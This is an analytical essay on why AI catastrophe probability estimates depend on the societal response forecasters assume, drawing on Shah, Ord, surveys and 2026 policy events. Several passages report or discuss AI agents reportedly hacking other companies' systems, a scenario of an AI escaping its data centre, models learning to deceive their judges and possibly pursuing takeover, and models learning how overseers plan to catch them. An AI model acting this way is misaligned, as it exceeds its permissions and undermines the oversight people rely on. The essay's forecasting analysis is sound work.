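Not all the commenters on Schubert's post were convinced. One listed disasters that people had plenty of time to prevent. Diplomats had over a month to stop the First World War. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, and its crew still sent lifeboats away half empty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders assumed that the authorities had tamed the business cycle. Schubert replied that his claim was only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than others expect.

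That is a fair reply, but it makes his claim hard to test, because lists of disasters and averted disasters can't show whether it is true. Somebody would have to collect a representative sample of old predictions and compare what the forecasters expected people to do with what people did. Another commenter proposed this and admitted it would be hard.

Some of the averted disasters may not belong on the list. One commenter cited a "law" from the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always avoids a disaster it can see coming slowly. Adams's examples included nuclear war and mass starvation, which the economist Thomas Malthus had warned of around 1800. Someone pointed out that Malthus had predicted starvation only if the population grew without limit, which it didn't. Someone else objected that the world came very close to a nuclear launch several times before the Soviet Union unexpectedly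 fell apart peacefully, which is different from seeing a disaster coming and finding a way to avoid it. If the world survived the Cold War largely by luck, its survival is weak evidence about how people will respond next time.

A third commenter asked how many of the disasters on such lists had really been coming. If a disaster was never coming, its absence is not evidence about anyone's response. People still argue about whether this applies to the year 2000 bug. Programmers spent years on repairs and little went wrong, even in places that had repaired less. The historical record also can't include a case in which humanity failed to respond to a threat and went extinct, because nobody would be left to record it.

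The most useful part of the post is something Schubert added after reading the comments, a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It's unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. His examples were the financial crisis and possibly human-level AI.
- People can see it, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to outweigh more immediate concerns. He put climate change here.
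- Conflict gets in the way, as in 1914, or everyone would rather leave the cost to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between threats that meet these conditions and those that don't. If he's right, they should worry less about slow, visible dangers and possibly more about fast, hidden ones.

### Asteroids and Covid-19

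The response to asteroids was about as good as anyone could hope for. Scientists confirmed that asteroids make impact craters only in 1960, and proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs in 1980. Astronomers then won support from both parties in the US Congress for a search programme. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said astronomers had since found about 95% of the nearby asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and probably all four of the larger ones.

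None of Schubert's conditions applied to asteroids. The danger was undeniable, no company made money from it, and one country could afford the search alone. Astronomers were also lucky, because a comet hit Jupiter while they were seeking support, and Hollywood released two films about impacts in 1998. When asked whether other threats might get the same treatment, Ord said he was "not that optimistic".

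The asteroid search is the best example of humanity dealing with an existential risk, but it lowered the risk almost entirely in the evidential sense. In an average century, the chance of being hit by an asteroid more than ten kilometres across is about 1 in 1.5 million. For the coming century it is around a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known ones and none of them will hit. The existing ideas for deflecting asteroids wouldn't work on one that size.

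The response to Covid-19 was less encouraging. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that people would unite against a clear and present danger, and the pandemic hit Britain and the US in the month the book came out. In his 2024 talk, he judged that the unity had lasted only a few months before people split along the usual political lines. Specialists had expected governments to overspend on preventing the next pandemic for a while and then forget about it, but even the initial overspending didn't happen. Spending was disappointing in the UK and worse in the US.

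Scientists responded to Covid-19 far better than politicians did. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and experts expected this one to take at least two, but several were ready within a year. A forecaster in 2019 would have underestimated what laboratories would achieve and overestimated what treasuries would do.

Ordinary people can also do a lot without instructions, as Liberian families did during the Ebola epidemic. A similar response to AI is hard to imagine, because deleting a chatbot wouldn't protect a family from somebody else's superintelligence the way staying home can protect it from a virus. Nearly all of the response to AI therefore has to come from governments, companies and researchers.

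### The response to AI so far

Many stories about AI catastrophe include what Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". His example was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI tries to escape from its data centre and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had commented that this was implausible because people understand oil spills, whereas an accident with a new technology that gets more powerful every year would make them fear what comes next.

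Something like Hobbhahn's scenario happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. People did not forget it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord in which the companies promised, among other things, to work on keeping their AI from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". The next month, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI. So far Schubert and Barnett have been right about attention,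 and Ord was right that near misses would make people take the risk more seriously.

It's less clear what the attention has produced. Barnett's main evidence in 2023 was President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. A later president can revoke an executive order, so a forecaster shouldn't count one as a response that will last for decades.

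Trump's order of June 2026 was meant to promote innovation and cut burdensome regulation, as well as to protect computer systems against attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The government was tougher in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. This is stronger action than most forecasters would have expected from an administration that dislikes regulation, though it depends on officials' discretion.

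The September accord is voluntary. Trump called it "almost like a constitution", but the US is still leaving the big developers to regulate themselves, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House then set up a task force whose job includes reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

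In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards | December 2026 |
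| Put basic in-house standards for those safeguards into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

Outsiders can check these things, which is an improvement on the accord itself. But Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline and release its next model before an auditor reached a conclusion about it.

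European lawmakers have postponed some of the EU's binding AI rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but some will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay, contrasts this delay and a stalled British AI bill with polls showing that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers and that 80% of Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, and the Act deals with the most powerful general-purpose models separately. The delay shows that rules can be postponed after they become law, but it is only indirect evidence of how lawmakers would respond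 to catastrophic risk.

Competition, which is on Schubert's list, is the main reason to expect a weaker response than the polls suggest. In 2024 Ord worried that the race had spread from a few cautious laboratories to the largest companies on Earth, which would resist regulation and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became dangerous. The companies also have political influence. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who was by then deciding how to regulate OpenAI.

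Society's response also depends on how fast AI improves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Ord argued that if progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems, and even the US and China could agree not to build superintelligence. If AI made five years' progress in one, there might be no smaller accidents to prompt regulation, and the leading company could get so far ahead that everyone would race harder. People often have the least time to respond when the technology is most dangerous, so an estimate of the probability of catastrophe that treats the speed of AI progress and the political response as independent will be too low.

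### When attention isn't enough

Barnett distinguished whether governments would act from whether they would act well. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the US would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He also warned that lawmakers often regulate technology badly. In 1998, for example, Congress tried to stop piracy by making it illegal to get around copy protection, even for people who weren't infringing copyright. He accepted that if the technical problem is hard enough, good rules might barely reduce the risk of extinction.

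The same distinction applies to A's "strong response", which has to be both large and competent. Suppose that at the start of 2026 she saw a 75% chance that governments would take the danger seriously, and assumed that a large and competent effort would follow if they did. By December governments are paying attention, but after seeing what they have done so far, she thinks there is only a 50% chance that such an effort will follow. Her probability of a strong response falls from 75% to 50%, just as it would have if the bill had died, and her estimate of catastrophe rises from 17.5% to 25%, even though politicians took more interest in AI than she had expected. She would have reason to lower that estimate again if the auditors finished their work and published their findings, and a company held back a model because of them.

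## The forecaster's own efforts

Many people who state a probability of AI catastrophe also work to prevent one, so their work is part of society's response to AI. They seldom say whether their estimate takes into account that they might succeed. This matters to anyone deciding whether to join or fund them, because a low probability could mean either that they have little left to do or that they expect their work to succeed.

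Rohin Shah gave the best-documented estimate of this kind in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley and more hopeful than most people in his field. He put the chance that things would go well at about 90%. People have since quoted this estimate in several wordings, which differ on what would go well and whose work he was leaving out.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The number comes from an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said it felt like 80 to 90%. He worried that 90% was far too confident, since nobody can predict the future, but he settled on it.

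Bergal's introduction to the transcript in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019) shortens the condition to "without additional intervention". The summary above the transcript has a longer, more careful version, and Shah used another in his newsletter a few months later.

| Wording | What has a 90% chance | Whose work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Things go well | "Us", doing safety research or something like it |
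| Bergal's introduction | AI systems are safe | Not specified |
| AI Impacts' summary | AI doesn't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" | Current longtermists |
| Shah's newsletter | AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe | Longtermists |

Longtermists think that protecting the distant future is one of the most important things anyone can do, and many of them work on AI risk for that reason. Shah used "adversarial optimisation" to mean an AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want.

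Shah's optimism about AI depended on people working to make it safe, which someone who read only Bergal's introduction could miss. His main reason for optimism was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and AI researchers would then fix the underlying problem. He gave the example of fairness, which many researchers soon began working on after somebody noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. When he imagined AI going from below human level to far beyond it within a week, which would leave no time for repairs, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more.

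So the 90% assumes a substantial response from everyone except one group. That baseline differs from both business as usual and no effort. It also differs from the baseline behind Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, which includes whatever the people already worried about AI manage to do.

### A question that changed its own subject

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been collecting estimates of AI risk and finding them hard to compare, objected in the comments on a copy of Bergal's post. If there was a 90% chance that things would go well, and also a 90% chance that hostile AI wouldn't cause extinction, then extinction by hostile AI had to account for the entire remaining 10%. This implied almost no chance that AI would ruin the future in another way, such as by corrupting people's values while keeping them alive, and Dai thought that was much too strong a claim.

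Shah replied that the wording in AI Impacts' summary was the best. Throughout the interview he had been thinking only about AI systems with goals that people don't share, and the transcript includes a note saying so at his request. He hadn't narrowed the subject deliberately. He expected safety research to help mainly with that danger, so when Bergal asked him to imagine a world without more safety research, he thought of that danger and estimated the chance of it alone.

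Dai pressed Shah on disasters that leave people alive. Shah mostly declined to give a number, because it depended on how people's "actual" values were defined, and he could imagine definitions that gave answers from about 0% to over 90%. He accepted that an AI with the wrong goals might ruin the future without killing everyone, and that his original 10% had to include this possibility.

He also asked readers not to take the number too seriously. At another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have answered 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. Answers between 80% and 95% imply a risk of catastrophe between 5% and 20%, a fourfold range. That variation could be larger than the difference longtermists' efforts would make to his estimate.

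### Where the 5% came from

Michael Aird's 2020 database of existential risk estimates lists two figures for Shah, about 10% if longtermists don't intervene further and about 5% unconditionally. Aird marks both as his own interpretation of comments that Shah may not have meant literally.

Aird was right to be careful. Shah mentioned the 5% while arguing that he and Ord didn't disagree much. Shah had assumed no action from longtermists in his own 10%, whereas Ord had assumed in his 20% that people would build AI more intelligent than themselves this century. To compare the two, Shah wrote, "Let's say that action from longtermists can halve the risk", which gave 5%. He later described the 5% as "very made up", even more so than the 10%. Because he assumed the halving, the two figures aren't evidence that longtermists' work halves the risk.

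The comments support Aird's reading of the two baselines. When a commenter asked Shah whether "no action from longtermists" was a special condition he had to add to his picture of the world, he answered "Oh yeah, definitely." He expected longtermists to act, and got 10% by assuming they wouldn't. According to Shah, Ord preferred not to impose such conditions, because it's usually unclear what they cover, but liked this one when they talked about it.

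Later in the same exchange, Shah wrote that he had become pessimistic about worlds in which AI's abilities jump suddenly. He thought this should "maybe" add about five percentage points to the risk without longtermists and about four to his unconditional estimate. Aird calculated the new totals as 15% without longtermists and 9% unconditionally. On these numbers, longtermists would remove half of the original ten points of risk but only one of the five added points. Shah seems to have thought they could do much less about a sudden jump, which fits his view that people solve problems by noticing them early.

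The commenter also asked what would happen if longtermists did much more than expected. Shah guessed that a lot more effort would lower the risk only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, partly because he already expected effort to grow and use up the easiest opportunities. If the work turned out very successful, he could imagine a risk of 1 in 1,000. "With our intervention" could therefore mean either that people put in more effort or that their work succeeds, which are very different assumptions.

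None of these figures is adjusted for other people's opinions. Aird quotes Shah elsewhere as saying that the 5% was his view before he made that adjustment, so it is "all-things-considered" in only one of the two senses.

### Shah's view in 2026

These figures are no longer current. Shah, who runs the Google DeepMind team that works on making human-level and more powerful AI safe, discussed the danger again in an 80,000 Hours interview published in 2026. He still thinks it plausible that AI will end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but he has seen no compelling argument that this happens by default. Wiblin, who interviewed him, sums up his position as "plausible but unlikely".

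In his reply to Cotra's story about Magma, Shah agrees that companies could easily train an AI to deceive the people who judge it. But the training tasks last a week or perhaps a month, so he would expect the AI to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world is a much longer project. Shah knows of no argument that rules out the possibility that an AI might carry its habit of deception over to such a project, but he doesn't think it's the natural prediction.

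He still expects people to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He isn't much reassured by how well today's models behave, because the problems that first worried him haven't fully arrived yet. One of these is checking the work of a system whose reasoning no human can follow.

Who counts as "us" has changed more than Shah's optimism has. In 2019 he could separate longtermists from the AI researchers who would fix problems as they arose. He now works on fixing those problems as an AI researcher at a large company, and he expects the ordinary methods used by his team and its counterparts to be enough. He told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI technically safe. To repeat the 2019 estimate, he would have to decide whether to exclude his own team's work.

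His optimism also depends on people being able to see what AI systems are doing. In September 2026, he and his colleague Anca Dragan published an essay with the DeepMind Institute about keeping AI reasoning readable. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they found a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to reverse the decline, and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent. If they don't design models this way, people will have less of the early warning Shah has relied on since 2019.

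### Who "us" is

Forecaster A's 17.5% assumes a 75% chance of a strong response that would cut the risk from 40% to 10%. She can use the same numbers to work out a figure "without us". Suppose she works for a campaign for AI safety laws, and thinks the chance of a strong response would be 70% without her and 35% without her whole movement.

| Whose work A leaves out | Chance of a strong response | Probability of catastrophe |
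|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 75% | 17.5% |
| Her own | 70% | 19% |
| Her whole movement's | 35% | 29.5% |
| Everybody's added effort | 0% | 40% |

(An individual who raised the chance of a strong response by five percentage points would be astonishingly influential, but a smaller number would be hard to see in the table.)

A could truthfully give either 19% or 29.5% as her estimate "if we do nothing more". The 19% helps her decide whether to quit, and the 29.5% helps a donor decide whether to fund the whole movement. A donor who saw only the 19% would conclude that the movement achieves an eighth of what it actually achieves.

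In 2019, Christiano estimated the effects of both a concerted effort by longtermists and one extra person. He thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and by Shah's account he thought the concerted effort could bring that down to 5%. Aird also records Christiano's guess that one extra person could "easily" improve the future's expected value by about one part in 20,000, which is a thousandth of the gain from the concerted effort. Christiano called all his numbers "very made up", and they measure lost value rather than the probability of a catastrophe, but they show how much a forecast that leaves out only the forecaster's own efforts can differ from one that leaves out the whole group's.

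The contributions of all the groups needn't add up to the total. Suppose a bill needs both A's movement and a group of sympathetic legislators to pass. It would fail if either were missing, so each can claim the bill's entire effect, and their claims add up to twice what the bill achieves. One reader of Shah's newsletter imagined a more extreme case, in which AI, pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to destroy civilisation unless somebody dealt with them. Dealing with any two would achieve nothing unless somebody also dealt with the third.

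The opposite happens when groups can replace each other. Shah saw longtermists as one of many groups that argue for caution, and expected somebody to raise most of the important considerations whenever society makes a decision this big. If he's right, losing one group does less damage than its members might think, because others would do some of its work. A forecaster who leaves out "us" therefore has to decide whether anyone else would step in, and whether the group disappears today or never existed. If the field of AI safety had never existed, the forecast would also have to leave out its past discoveries.

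### Predicting what you are about to decide

A's 17.5% includes a prediction about her own actions. If she hasn't decided whether to stay with the campaign next year, some philosophers would say she can't make that prediction, because nobody can have a credence about an act while deliberating over whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view, often summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

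One of their arguments concerns the way philosophers often measure a credence, by the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose a friend offers A a bet that pays £1,000 if she stays. Because she can win it by staying, what she would pay for it depends on whether £1,000 is enough to make her want to stay. Her friend can't learn from that price how likely she thought she was to stay before he mentioned the money. They also argued that a credence about whether she will stay would be useless to her. To decide, she has to compare what will happen if she stays with what will happen if she leaves, and the probability that she stays doesn't enter into that comparison.

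Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and thought that neither succeeded. A thermometer that heats the water measures it badly, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that people can rationally assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. A's colleagues surely have some idea whether she'll stay, and she knows more about herself than they do. The probability could also help her with other decisions, such as whether to renew the lease on her flat.

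Yang Liu and Huw Price defended a core of the older view in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), but argued that much of the dispute was about terminology. Someone deciding whether to stay answers "will I stay?" by answering "shall I stay?". Her answer is a decision, so she can't also use it as evidence about what to decide. She can look at her own record as a colleague would, but while she does, she is predicting rather than deciding.

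If Levi and Spohn are right, A has no unconditional estimate until she decides, and should give two numbers, 17.5% if she stays and 19% if she leaves. If Hájek is right and she thinks she's 80% likely to stay, she can give their weighted average, 17.8%. For A's single choice, it matters very little who is right, because no forecast of AI catastrophe is precise enough for that difference to matter.

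Although the movement's work makes a difference of 12 percentage points, A can put a probability on nearly everything it will do, even on Levi and Spohn's view. The movement consists of thousands of people over many years, and hardly any of its work is up to A today. She has to predict whether her colleagues will keep working, just as she has to predict the behaviour of Congress. The same is true of her own behaviour in 2031, since she isn't deciding about that now. The exception would be a committee that was meeting to decide whether to shut the whole movement down. Its members would have to work with two numbers, 17.5% and 29.5%, until they had voted.

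Liu and Price's point matters more in practice. The risk is as low as 17.5% partly because A predicted that members of the movement would keep working on it. If every member decided that 17.5% wasn't so bad and stopped, the risk would be 29.5%. A member deciding whether to stop needs to know how much difference her own leaving would make, and she can't work that out from the 17.5%.

### Planning around your own failures

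People who are allowed to predict their own behaviour will sometimes predict that they'll behave badly. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He's the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, which would be worse than declining and letting somebody else do it.

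Jackson and Pargetter thought he ought to decline. Their view is called *actualism*, because it judges an option by what the person would actually do after taking it. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, and his laziness is no excuse for not taking it.

A's movement could face the same problem. Suppose it can either pay for independent audits of AI companies or begin a five-year campaign for an international treaty:

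| What the movement does | Chance of a strong response | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for audits | 75% | 17.5% |
| Begins the treaty campaign and finishes it | 85% | 14.5% |
| Begins the treaty campaign and gives up | 60% | 22% |

The movement has abandoned most of its long campaigns, so A thinks it's only 30% likely to finish this one. Weighting the last two rows by that estimate gives a 19.75% probability of catastrophe if the movement begins the campaign. An actualist would choose the audits, while a possibilist would begin the campaign because the movement could finish it if it tried. The campaign would be less risky than the audits only if the movement were more than 60% likely to finish it, since at 60% the risks are equal (60% × 14.5% + 40% × 22% = 17.5%).

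Possibilists fairly object that actualism lets people excuse themselves from hard duties by being unreliable. Still, 22% is a large risk to take for a plan that would have been best if somebody else had been carrying it out. Most members of the movement can also avoid the dispute, because possibilists ask what a person could do herself and take what other people will do as given. If A expects her colleagues to lose interest, even a possibilist would let her plan around that.

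Whichever view of duty is right, an unconditional estimate has to include the failures, because a forecast is about what people will do. The 14.5% is a legitimate conditional estimate, but the movement would mislead people if it published that figure as its p(doom) on the day it launched the campaign.

One solution is to make failure less likely, for example by raising all five years of funding before starting. AI companies have tried something similar by publishing safety commitments, but Shah argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that these don't really bind anyone. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used the word "commit" often, and the company later weakened much of that language. Shah thought Google's equivalent, which critics called unambitious because it never used the word, gave the public a better idea of what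 the company would do.

But he didn't regard Anthropic's retreat as a failure of will. Researchers keep changing their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, many wanted to train models on more papers about AI safety so that the models could help with the research. Now many would rather remove those papers, partly because a model could learn from them how people plan to catch it misbehaving. A company that had promised to follow the earlier plan would have to choose between keeping its promise and doing what its researchers thought was safer. A forecaster who expects a company to break its promises still has to ask whether breaking them would make a catastrophe more likely.

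## Why unlabelled figures cannot be compared

Ord and Shah both said what response they assumed in their estimates, though Shah did so only in a long exchange of comments. Few other forecasters have done this, and most surveys haven't included the question. People compare the figures anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated 2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The paper then gives Ord's 1 in 6 as his probability of the same event. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that leave people alive, and he assumed a response that would halve the risk. Nobody knows what response the Metaculus users assumed.

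### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is one of the most quoted. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered it, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The extinction question began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and gave the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half the respondents got that version. The rest got one of two variants, and AI Impacts decided at random who got which:

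| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Time limit | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the three wordings mentions a policy response. One respondent could assume that governments never pass another AI law, another could assume a global treaty, and both answers would go into the same average.

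The random assignment also shows how easily wording changes these numbers. If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one, as in the smaller 2022 survey. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen. A clause about regulation might shift the answers just as much, for reasons that have little to do with regulation.

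AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads it, still listed the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a much shorter survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces its two questions. Both asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports 44 responses, with medians of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

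The question about research mentions effort but does not state a baseline. Respondents have to guess how much effort people will make and judge whether it will turn out to have been too little. Oddly, someone who is sure that AI will ruin the future, and equally sure that no amount of research could prevent it, should answer 0%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament specified the event (extinction) and the date (2100) but not the policy response forecasters should assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament's result as roughly 3%, which was the experts' median and about eight times the superforecasters' median.

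The institute has itself mislabelled a figure. It asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected, as one of them recounts in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Forecasts of colleagues' votes and forecasts of AI progress can both be given as percentages, so readers need a label to tell them apart.

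### What public figures have said

In public statements from 2026, the response is sometimes stated, sometimes implied and sometimes missing, as it was from Hubinger's post.

Coxon gave a baseline when he testified to the New York City Council in October. "On the current path," he said, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. Gioino (2026) quoted the whole sentence, but the headline, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, left out "on the current path". That phrase is also as ambiguous as "by default".

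At the same hearing, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Gioino's article gives no baseline for this figure. Turner and Coxon may agree, even though Turner sounds more optimistic. Suppose someone puts the risk at 55% on the current path and 10% with a strong response, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a strong response. That person's unconditional estimate would be 32.5%, so they could truthfully say both "more likely than not, on the current path" and "roughly one in three".

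In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in *Time*, Irving wrote that he believed there was about a 50% chance "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans, and that people's actions over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome. His 50% therefore depends on those actions, but he doesn't specify in that sentence which ones he assumed. Irving wants AI development paused now. If his 50% allows for a fair chance of a pause, he must think the risk without one is higher.

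Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". His warning is conditional and includes no number. It doesn't commit him to any view about how likely people are to act, or how much safer they would be if they did.

The most careful comparison is in a footnote to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a paper that calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Klainerman lists several insiders' figures and notes that they rest on different assumptions. They include Hubinger's, Irving's, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams, which assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If that condition were left out, Williams would seem to think AI about seven times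 as dangerous as Hubinger does, and over a shorter period. Even when it is included, a reader can't tell how much safety work Williams expects companies to do voluntarily.

### Aird's database

Aird's database of existential risk estimates is the most systematic attempt to keep such figures separate. He started it in 2020 after noticing how often people relied on one informal 2008 survey of only 13 participants. In the post announcing it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, he wrote that the survey had probably influenced his choice of career.

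Aird's spreadsheet lists unconditional estimates on the main sheet and conditional ones on a separate sheet. Sorting them requires working out what each person meant, and Aird warns on the opening page that it is often hard to tell, for example, "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed". He asks readers to tell him where he has misread someone. He also warns that most estimates within a category aren't of exactly the same thing, and that the estimates aren't independent, because many of the forecasters had seen one another's numbers.

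He last updated the database in May 2023, but the statements from 2026 show how hard the sorting is. Williams's 70% would go on the conditional sheet. Hubinger's 10% would probably go on the main sheet because he stated no condition, and there it would look like a forecast that accounts for everything people will do. Coxon's "on the current path" could go on either sheet, depending on whether he meant it as a condition or a turn of phrase.

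### One number, two opinions

Forecaster B is less frightened of AI than forecaster A and more cynical about politics, but has the same unconditional estimate:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under business as usual | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with a strong response | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a strong response | 75% | 25% |
| Unconditional estimate | 17.5% | 17.5% |

B's figure is 75% × 20% + 25% × 10%, or 15% + 2.5% = 17.5%. A's estimate of the danger on the present course is twice B's, and her estimate of the chance that governments will do something about it is three times B's. Yet a newspaper that asked both of them for a p(doom) would report that they agreed.

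A and B would also give a donor different advice, even though their estimates are identical. Suppose the donor could raise the chance of a strong response by ten percentage points. A thinks this would cut the risk of catastrophe by three points, while B thinks it would cut it by one. The donor needs to know which of them is right, and can't learn that from the estimates.

Their agreement may not last either. If by 2028 it is obvious that no strong response is coming, A will say 40% and B will say 20%. People will look for a new disagreement to explain the gap, although A and B will have disagreed all along.

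People who agree can also give different figures. Suppose a hundred people share all of A's beliefs but interpret a survey question in two ways, so half answer 40% and half answer 17.5%. The survey would show a wide split and a mean of 28.75%, which none of them believes on either interpretation. That mean would still look like a sensible opinion, because A would give the same figure if she thought a strong response was 37.5% likely.

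Reporting the median doesn't solve this. If 51 of 101 such people answer 40% and the other 50 answer 17.5%, the median is 40%. If one of the 51 reads the question differently next year and answers 17.5%, the median falls to 17.5%.

### Why a figure falls

People often treat a change in someone's p(doom) as news about AI. Suppose A's figure falls from 17.5% to 10%. Any one of three changes could have caused it:

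| What changed | Risk under business as usual | Chance of a strong response | Figure A gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 75% | 17.5% |
| She learns that AI is safer than she thought | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| She becomes certain that a strong response is coming | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| She starts answering "assuming people make a strong effort" | 40% | 75% | 10% |

Someone who hears only that A has "come down to 10%" can't tell which policy advice follows. If A has learned that AI is safer, the strong response no longer achieves anything, and governments could save the money. If she has become certain that there will be a strong response, cancelling it would raise the risk to 40%, so her optimism is a reason to continue it. If she has only changed how she reads the question, the fall is evidence only of that change.

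A figure can also stay the same while everything behind it changes. AI Impacts' median was 5% in 2022 and 5% in 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and politicians began to discuss extinction. Researchers may have been unmoved by all this, or they may have become more worried about the technology and more hopeful about regulation at the same time. (AI Impacts had also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six.)

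### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, attributes "at least some" of the gap between people who have thought hard about AI to their silently assuming different responses, but doesn't try to measure how much. There are several rival explanations, and some have better evidence, so the post doesn't establish that people mostly agree about AI and are only answering different questions.

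Estimates of the risk from AI depend on the event and the time span they cover. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics were confident that AI wouldn't destroy humanity this century, but not that it would turn out well.

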